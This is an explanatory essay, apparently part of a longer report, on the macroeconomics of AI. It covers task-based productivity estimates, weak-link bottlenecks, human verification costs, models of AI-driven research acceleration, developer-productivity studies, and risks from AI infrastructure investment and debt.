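The best-known cautious estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, which covers small changes in cost. When a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by the percentage saved times the task's share of all costs. If a task that accounts for 2% of costs gets 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. For AI as a whole, Acemoglu calculates

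TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving ≈ 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the total over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

He calculated both inputs from earlier studies. AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, and he used research on computer vision to assume that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. To estimate the saving, he averaged the results of two experiments. In one, customer-service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour, and in the other, professionals with ChatGPT took 40% less time to write documents. The average is a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is 14.4%.

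Both inputs would rise if current methods produced more capable AI. The first row below is Acemoglu's estimate, and the others apply his formula to illustrative numbers.

| | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI is worth using for every task it could affect | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The same tasks, at half the cost | 20% | 50% | 10% |
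| Half of all tasks, at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Even if AI did the original 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the gain would be under 5%, so a large effect requires AI to take on many more tasks. Acemoglu's evidence on costs also comes from two experiments that used language models from 2023 or earlier and measured people working with a model's help, not a model doing the job alone. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices in a reply and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Over ten years that comes to about 7%, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

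Acemoglu thinks his 0.66% estimate may be too high because the experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context, and there is no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. Allowing for these tasks brings his estimate below 0.53%. His distinction is similar to the one between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgement. In METR's tests from late 2026, models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement.

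He also believes that generative AI could bring much larger gains, but only if the industry changes direction, perhaps including a major change in the architecture of LLMs. He wants systems that give workers reliable information, whereas the industry has concentrated on general conversational tools that behave like people. His claim that a change of direction is needed is a judgement about the industry and doesn't follow from his calculation, which has no term for architecture. It also doesn't imply that transformers can't reach AGI. Much of what he wants depends on what companies build and for whom, so a transformer trained for a different purpose might provide it.

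### How the remaining tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem treats each task's share of costs as fixed, which becomes a poor approximation once some tasks are nearly free. The effect on output then depends on how well more of a cheap task can make up for less of an expensive one, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, so a baker with a fixed supply of eggs can't make more cakes by adding flour. If σ is one or more, an unlimited supply of one input is enough to raise output without limit.

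The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that σ is below one, which makes every task essential. They call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

Suppose people do all the work in an economy. Half of spending goes on desk tasks, which AI then takes over, and half on care, repairs and other tasks that stay human. With σ at 0.5, output relative to its starting level is

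Y = 1 / (h/H + (1 − h)/M)

Here h is the share of spending that originally went to the human tasks, H is the output of those tasks relative to the start, and M is the same measure for the automated tasks. If AI makes M unlimited, the second term disappears and Y = H/h. If the same people do the human tasks as before, H is 1 and output doubles. If the former desk workers, who now have nothing to do, all move to the human tasks, H doubles and output is four times what it was.

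For any σ below one, the most that output can rise is

h^(−1/(1−σ)) times

If only 5% of spending is on tasks that people still do, the limit on output at σ = 0.5 is 400 times its original level. Output rises by a factor of 20 because the other tasks no longer constrain it, and by another factor of 20 because all the workers move to the remaining tasks.

The right value of σ is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which itself uses 0.61. The formula gives these limits, as multiples of the original output:

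| Share of spending that stays human | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 5% | 72 | 400 | About 2,200 |

Automating nearly all of the work would therefore allow far more than twice the output of automating half of it. OpenAI defines AGI by "most" valuable work, so a system that took over 51% of that work and one that took over 95% could both qualify. At σ = 0.5, though, the second would allow almost 100 times as much output as the first.

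These limits rest on generous assumptions. They assume that displaced workers can move freely into new jobs and do them as well as the people already there, though an accountant would need training to work as an electrician. They also assume that labour is the only scarce input, so shortages of land, machines or electricity never limit output. If nobody changed jobs, the limits at σ = 0.5 would fall from 4 to 2 and from 400 to 20.

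Jones and Tonetti make that more restrictive assumption when they estimate the effect of AI doing some tasks for free while everything else stays the same. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so doing all of its current tasks for free would raise output by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. For cognitive work in general, about two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of that pays for tasks a remote worker could do on a computer. Free and unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by about 18% at σ = 0.3. The result is very sensitive to σ, and at σ = 0.75 output would more than triple.

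The assumption about where people work matters almost as much. If displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, while capital stayed in its current uses, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 18%. A forecast of AI's effect over two or three years should probably be closer to 18%, because people need time to retrain and move.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that harm could come sooner than the benefits, because a failure in one link can stop everything that depends on it. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would leave most of the economy's bottlenecks in place,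 but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### If every bottleneck can be automated

Over a longer period, machines take over more of the tasks people do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people. Acemoglu's calculation applies a single saving to each task and leaves out the continuing fall in cost after the switch.

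Rising wages lead firms to automate more work, and a machine can replace people even if it never does the work as cheaply as they do today. For example, a firm that can hire an electrician for $50 an hour won't buy a robot that does the same work for $100 an hour. But if automation elsewhere makes the economy richer and electricians scarcer, their pay might rise above $100, and then the firm would buy the robot.

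The long-run outcome depends on whether automation ever reaches the last task. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, output rises a great deal and then grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year. But if machines can do everything, output no longer depends on the number of workers. Machines produce more machines and more ideas for improving them, and growth accelerates until, in the model, income becomes infinite at a particular date. The model produces this impossible result because its equations put no limit on energy or materials.

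Jones and Tonetti simulated both outcomes at two speeds of improvement. At the slower speed, machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is their estimate for American business since 1950. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The possibility of full automation makes almost no visible difference for 75 years, because people still do many tasks in either case.

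At the faster speed, every industry improves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks, so whether AI can do everything makes a large difference within a working lifetime.

The estimate behind the slower simulation is fragile. To measure how fast firms had automated tasks, Jones and Tonetti queried ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also relied on introspection to choose the figure for how quickly people improve, and they describe the paper as preliminary. The simulations are better evidence of how bottlenecks slow growth than of when anything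 will happen.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to economists' view that bottlenecks are a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the post discusses. The prediction is higher mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. They disagree about what AI will be able to do and when, which better economic theory can't settle.

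Physical work is the most obvious source of lasting bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If current methods master desk work but make slow progress in robotics, the 50% row in the table above is the most relevant, and even its figures are best read as upper limits. Better AI might help engineers design robots sooner, but factories would still have to build millions of them.

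Some tasks could stay human for other reasons. Jones and Tonetti also list professional sport, where people pay to watch other people, and delicate business negotiations. If customers simply prefer a human, a more capable machine won't replace one. But these tasks limit the rest of the economy only if it depends on them, and factories and hospitals would still run without human footballers.

### The cost of checking

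*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the need for people to check machines' work will become the main limit on growth. It compares the cost of having an AI agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of doing the task, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing.

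Suppose AI does every task in the economy, but people must check the results, which takes 5% of the time they used to spend producing the same output. They can then approve at most 20 times as much output as they used to produce. The limit is higher, at 400 times, when 5% of tasks stay human and σ is 0.5, because producers can partly replace scarce human work with cheap automated work. They can't replace a compulsory check with more unchecked output. For the seven-hour tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test, a one-hour review would limit output to seven times its original level.

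Catalini and colleagues think some AI products spread first because their output is easy to check. A user can judge a chatbot's reply, an image or a short piece of code in seconds, but an agent's plan for a company's next product might take months to judge. They expect competition to push firms to use such work without checking it, because the firm keeps the savings while others may bear part of the cost of a mistake. Measured output would then rise faster than real benefits.

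They also expect fewer people to be qualified to check AI's work in the future, because junior staff become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI may take over. Meanwhile, experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. Using one AI to check another would only partly help, since both may miss the same mistakes.

The case for checking as a bottleneck is weakest where software can do the checking, as Lean does for formal proofs. A programmer can run thousands of tests in the time it takes to read one function. A firm that can tolerate occasional errors may need to check only a sample of the work. Checking should be a much tighter bottleneck where mistakes are expensive and take a long time to appear, as in medicine or engineering.

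Catalini and colleagues argue that the exact threshold for human-level AI doesn't matter economically, because systems that differ greatly from people can still transform the economy. They expect search tools and continual learning to make up for the fixed weights of today's models. But a system's performance still affects how much checking it needs. If customers could trust a system's own account of what it had done, they might inspect one result in 100 instead of every one. Like Acemoglu, Catalini and colleagues treat reliability as a condition for large gains.

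### When AI does AI research

In these models, people or AI must improve the machines. If AI did that work, progress might accelerate and overcome limits that current methods can't. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, sets out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of computers and the number of human researchers stayed fixed.

The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work it gets from each unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. The level of AI technology, A, improves at the rate

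dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here R is the amount of research done and δ sets the scale. If λ is below one, doubling the research less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of the effort duplicates other work. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Progress keeps accelerating if two conditions both hold:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and cuts the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is σ. The first expression gives the returns to efficiency, and the second gives the returns to capability. In each case, a return above one means a round of research produces more than enough improvement to offset the added difficulty of the next round.

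Research output remains limited if AI only becomes more efficient or only learns to do more research tasks. If efficiency keeps rising but AI can do only half of the tasks, research can reach at most about six times the output of the human researchers alone, by the same formula as for the whole economy and with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. If AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, and the available computers can do the work of 1,000 researchers, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers has the equivalent of 2,000, and that number never grows.

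Tadepalli then estimated both returns from recent data. The efficiency estimate is based mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, combined with three estimates based on training. Together, these give efficiency growth of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale. Research staff have grown by 0.86 a year on the same scale, so the return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Doubling the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required factor of two.

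Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but published only totals. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 METR tasks. If an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli counted only 46% of the growth in horizons, because the rest came from more computing power. This gives a return of 3.45.

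To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Main estimate | Range covering 95% of draws | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The 49% depends on how the ranges were chosen, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it isn't the probability that self-sustaining acceleration will happen. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress is also the most important unknown. Acceleration continued in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of values for this rate, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

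The estimates may be too favourable. GPT-5 completes some METR tasks and fails others of similar length, which doesn't fit the assumption of a sharp limit on task length. METR's tasks are also tidier than research, where someone has to decide what is worth trying. If models can't make that decision well, the share of work that needs people could stop shrinking even while time horizons keep growing.

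The efficiency estimate uses data from years when computing power was growing quickly, but the question is what would happen if that growth stopped. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests that some efficiency gains come only with larger training runs. Tadepalli also counts the computing power needed to run the automated researchers but not the power needed for their experiments.

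Tadepalli describes a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues that also distinguishes capability from efficiency. The paper focuses on measuring how research responds overall to each, rather than deriving that response from a model of individual tasks. This approach needs fewer assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that a task model can make better use of historical data.

Even if AI research sped up rapidly, the rest of the economy wouldn't immediately follow. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the same automated tasks produce goods and ideas, so a bottleneck in one also slows the other. Tadepalli's model covers only AI research, most of which happens on computers. AI laboratories could therefore make years of progress in months while hospitals and building sites changed slowly.

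If the loop did work, the limits of today's architecture would matter less. Current methods would only have to do enough AI research to find a better design, and much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can measure. Even if sceptics are right that transformers will never learn an office job as people do, some other system could do so sooner than they expect.

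The architecture still affects whether the loop starts. Tadepalli's formula assumes that the share of research only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero as technology improves. If transformers can't do some essential part of the research, such as recognising that a standard benchmark measures the wrong thing, that share stops shrinking, and human work limits the speed of research until people find a better method themselves.

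## What economic data show, and what the investment assumes

Current methods have changed ordinary software development, though they have not taken over AI research. The two involve many of the same tasks, and software development leaves detailed records that economists can use to see how much of a large gain at one stage of a job reaches the final product.

### A company that set out to double its output

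In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to a shared program. The company paid for commercial AI tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

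Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other changes at the company could explain part of the increase. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

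The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal code that becomes hard to maintain after a year or two.

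Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference.

### From written code to software people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of the process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers who used all three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

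| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the decline with the same kind of weak-link model that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human effort, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is only 0.25. Suppose a stage originally depends equally on code and human review, and the amount of review stays the same. Then 2.8 times as much code raises the stage's output by about 24%, while unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Since more code can add little beyond that 24%, any large further gain has to come from faster review or from needing less of it.

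At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing, which may be one reason output kept rising. Whether this removed a bottleneck or only delayed the consequences of mistakes depends on how good the AI reviewers are.

Extra releases also need users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

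Counts of activity can also exaggerate the gain, because an agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 50. *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of 160,097 developers published in Science in January 2026, estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. Those estimates can't reflect the agents released since. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved since then, but the trial shows that people can adopt a tool before it saves them time.

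### Adoption, profits and young workers

Outside software, more companies are using AI, but its effect is harder to find in their accounts. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change in the survey question, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). A firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

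McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who report any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits could lag because companies pay for new systems and training first. They could also stay flat even if AI works well, because competing firms that all save money may have to pass the savings on to customers. Survey answers about profit are also rough, since few companies can say what they would have earned without AI.

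The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*. One explanation is that AI does the routine work firms used to give beginners, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. Firms can also stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people, so any effect should reach young workers first.

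Other explanations fit part of the pattern. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI. Managers may also have stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*) linked surveys on chatbot use to official records for 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before most firms had AI agents. If AI is the cause, the gap should be widest at firms that use it most and remain after interest rates and technology hiring return to normal.

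So far, the effect of building AI is easier to see in the economy as a whole than the effect of using it. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes investment in AI as a "demand impulse" that has offset some of the damage from high energy prices. The IMF forecasts global growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. A data centre adds to output while workers are building it, whether or not anyone later makes good use of its computers. Strong growth during a building boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made other work more productive.

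### Why the total effect could still be small

AI may have had little effect on total output because it can't do most tasks, because it can't do them dependably, or because firms haven't yet used it for tasks it could do well. If AI can do half of all tasks, is dependable enough for 40% of those, and firms use it for 20% of the tasks it can do dependably, then it does 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%, of all tasks. Doubling any of the three numbers raises the total to 8%, so national statistics can't show which one changed.

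More detailed data could separate them:

| Main obstacle | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| AI can't do the task | Output jumps soon after a better model arrives, even at firms that already use AI heavily |
| AI can't do it dependably | People spend much of the time they save on checking and redoing AI's work |
| Firms don't yet use AI for it | Firms with the same model get very different results, and slow adopters catch up without a better one |

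He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three model releases and could not. Developers were using AI more every month, and a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues did find that the gains followed the timing of major releases, which suggests that capability matters. But developers in the study by He and colleagues produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months of using AI and about twice their earlier output after nine. Some of that increase may come from skill that any user needs time to build.

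A company could get a better answer by randomly assigning teams to a new model or the old one and recording how long each team spends checking the results. It would also need to test whether the model is as dependable as each job requires. GDPval and τ-bench provide some of this evidence, but an employer would learn more about its own jobs from its records of corrected and abandoned work.

### The case for slow diffusion, and the reply

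Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if methods improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate four stages: the invention of methods, the development of products, the first use of those products, and the slower reorganisation of work and law around them. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up the later stages.

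One of their examples is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. People often find such faults only through use, and hospitals have good reason to move slowly where mistakes can kill.

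Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are old, but the distinction also applies to the Census figures.

Dwarkesh Patel replied to such arguments in December 2025. He thinks people blame slow diffusion for what is really AI's lack of ability. If an AI were like a human worker on a server, he argued, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and a firm could copy one that already did the job well. Electric motors required a different factory layout, whereas a new employee usually fits into the existing organisation. A system that could learn a job might therefore avoid much of the reorganisation that Narayanan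 and Kapoor expect.

Patel's argument is strongest where firms are slow because someone has to set up an AI system, correct it and work around its gaps. It is weaker where a law requires a doctor's signature, or where nobody has decided who pays for an AI's mistakes. Those legal and liability questions would delay the use of even very capable systems until people settled them, although the systems might help gather the evidence.

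Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Growth this fast makes it harder to argue that firms have barely begun to try AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying it is an early stage of adopting it.

### Capital spending and revenue

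The largest investors are the hyperscalers, companies that run large networks of data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI.

Anthropic's revenue figures come from its prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. American rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but usually not figures for part of a year. OpenAI publishes no such accounts. Its figures below are annualised, meaning they project recent revenue over a full year.

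| Company and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual figure from the prospectus |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Part-year figure, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion, annualised | Company statement, unaudited |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Near $70 billion, annualised | Axios, citing unnamed sources; unaudited and unconfirmed |

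Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $16.96 billion. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Its much larger net loss of about $104 billion over nine months comes mostly from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, not from running the business. Computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion for the nine months, or 57% of revenue.

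Financial Express also reports that Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. The company could pay this without human-level AI if its revenue keeps growing and it can cover its other costs. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, slow growth could leave Anthropic short of cash because customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of the computing cost is fixed.

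The hyperscalers need a larger increase in revenue. Suppose 60% of the $725 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and the rest buys buildings that last 20. That year's investment would then cost about $100 billion a year in depreciation. After five years of equal spending, the annual cost would be about $500 billion, before electricity, staff or any return to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic take in roughly $140 billion a year combined, if the unconfirmed OpenAI figure is right, and only part of that goes to cloud companies. Much of the rest will have to come from advertising, the hyperscalers' own products and other cloud customers.

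Some of the plans assume large advances in AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without this. Anthropic also needs to stay ahead of them in the meantime. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

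### What would lose value if transformers stalled or something replaced them

If transformers stopped improving, today's models would still be useful, but their makers would lose their lead. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. It also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. At the lower price, a seller must process 34 times as much text to earn the same revenue. A Morningstar analyst still expects total spending to hold up even if prices fall another 90%, as long as use keeps growing at its current rate.

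A replacement would hurt different assets, depending on the computing it needed:

| Asset | Transformers stall | A better design runs on the same chips | A better design needs far less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips built only for transformers | Still usable | Lose most of their value | Lose most of their value |
| General accelerators | Still usable, perhaps for longer | Keep their value | Lose value unless use grows enough |
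| Buildings with power | Still usable, but fewer new ones needed | Keep their value | Lose value unless use grows enough |

Only a small part of the industry's equipment depends on the transformer itself. For example, the startup Etched announced a chip in 2024 that has the transformer's operations built into its circuits, which makes it faster at those operations but unable to run many other kinds of network. Even a partial move away from the transformer could be a problem for such a chip, because it might lack operations that other designs need, such as those for the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid.

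Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units are more flexible, because they multiply matrices quickly and most alternatives to the transformer also depend on matrix multiplication. The field has already changed architecture once without changing the kind of chip it used. Researchers trained LSTMs on graphics processors, and Google's team trained the first transformer on them too.

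These general accelerators are more exposed to a sharp fall in the computing each task requires. If a new design needed a tenth as much computing, people would have to use AI ten times as much to keep the same number of chips in use. They might, since cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile, and spending has grown while prices have fallen steeply. A design that needed less memory but as much arithmetic would mainly hurt the makers of memory chips.

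Chips also lose value when better ones arrive, even if the architecture stays the same. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns that the companies' debts outlast the useful life of much of what they finance, especially advanced chips, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. A company that takes out a ten-year loan to buy chips that last five years will have to replace them while still paying off the loan. If models stopped improving, owners might keep old chips longer, which would ease this problem but hurt chip sellers.

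Land, buildings and connections to the electricity grid should hold their value best. They last for decades, and new connections can take years to get. An owner could install different chips or rent out the site for other computing. But a remote site designed for AI may have few other users, and a borrower can go bankrupt even if it owns something useful. The Independent's *Is there an AI bubble?* reports that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has called the boom an industrial bubble that would benefit society even if it burst. Even if society kept the data centres, their first investors could lose their money.

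### What central banks and the IMF fear

The Independent reports that the risks the Bank of England named in October 2025 included shortages of electricity, data or chips that could slow AI's progress, and advances that could reduce the need for the infrastructure companies are building. If such advances happen, investors could lose money even if AI does very well.

A year later, the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report described both kinds of disappointment. It cited "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment or bring smaller economic gains than people expect, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The IMF is also more worried about borrowing than before. Hyperscalers account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those with a low estimated risk of default), up from less than 1% in 2024. A fall in share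 prices could therefore spread to debt, and could get worse if investors who had borrowed to buy were forced to sell.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says current share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". It adds that circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in and buy from each other, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. If a chipmaker lends a customer $10 billion and the customer spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies has yet paid for any AI. The ECB doesn't expect large direct losses at banks, though losses could reach them through investment funds and other institutions.

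According to Realtid, the ECB estimates hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion by mid-2026. Most hyperscalers have also invested more in AI infrastructure this year than they generated in cash from operations. The ECB compares the rapid shift to borrowing with the dotcom and American mortgage bubbles, but does not call AI a bubble.

### AI can pay without being human-level

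None of these warnings depends on whether AGI is possible. An AI that never learns a job the way a person does can still earn more than it costs. In He's study, the company's spending on one coding tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself if it makes the developer's work about 6% more valuable, not counting the time others spend on review. Demirer and colleagues measured a gain in releases well above 6%, though releases that nobody uses may add no value.

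AI's value to its users is also different from its suppliers' profit. Yeni Şafak puts Anthropic's valuation at $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or 15 to 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors who buy at that price are counting on years of growth and on Anthropic keeping some pricing power. If transformers stalled near their present level, customers might keep using them for decades and pay little more than the cost of chips and electricity.

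If three companies had human-level AI and free versions followed within months, competition could give most of the benefit to customers. The owners of scarce inputs, such as sites with access to electricity, might then earn more than the laboratories that developed the AI.
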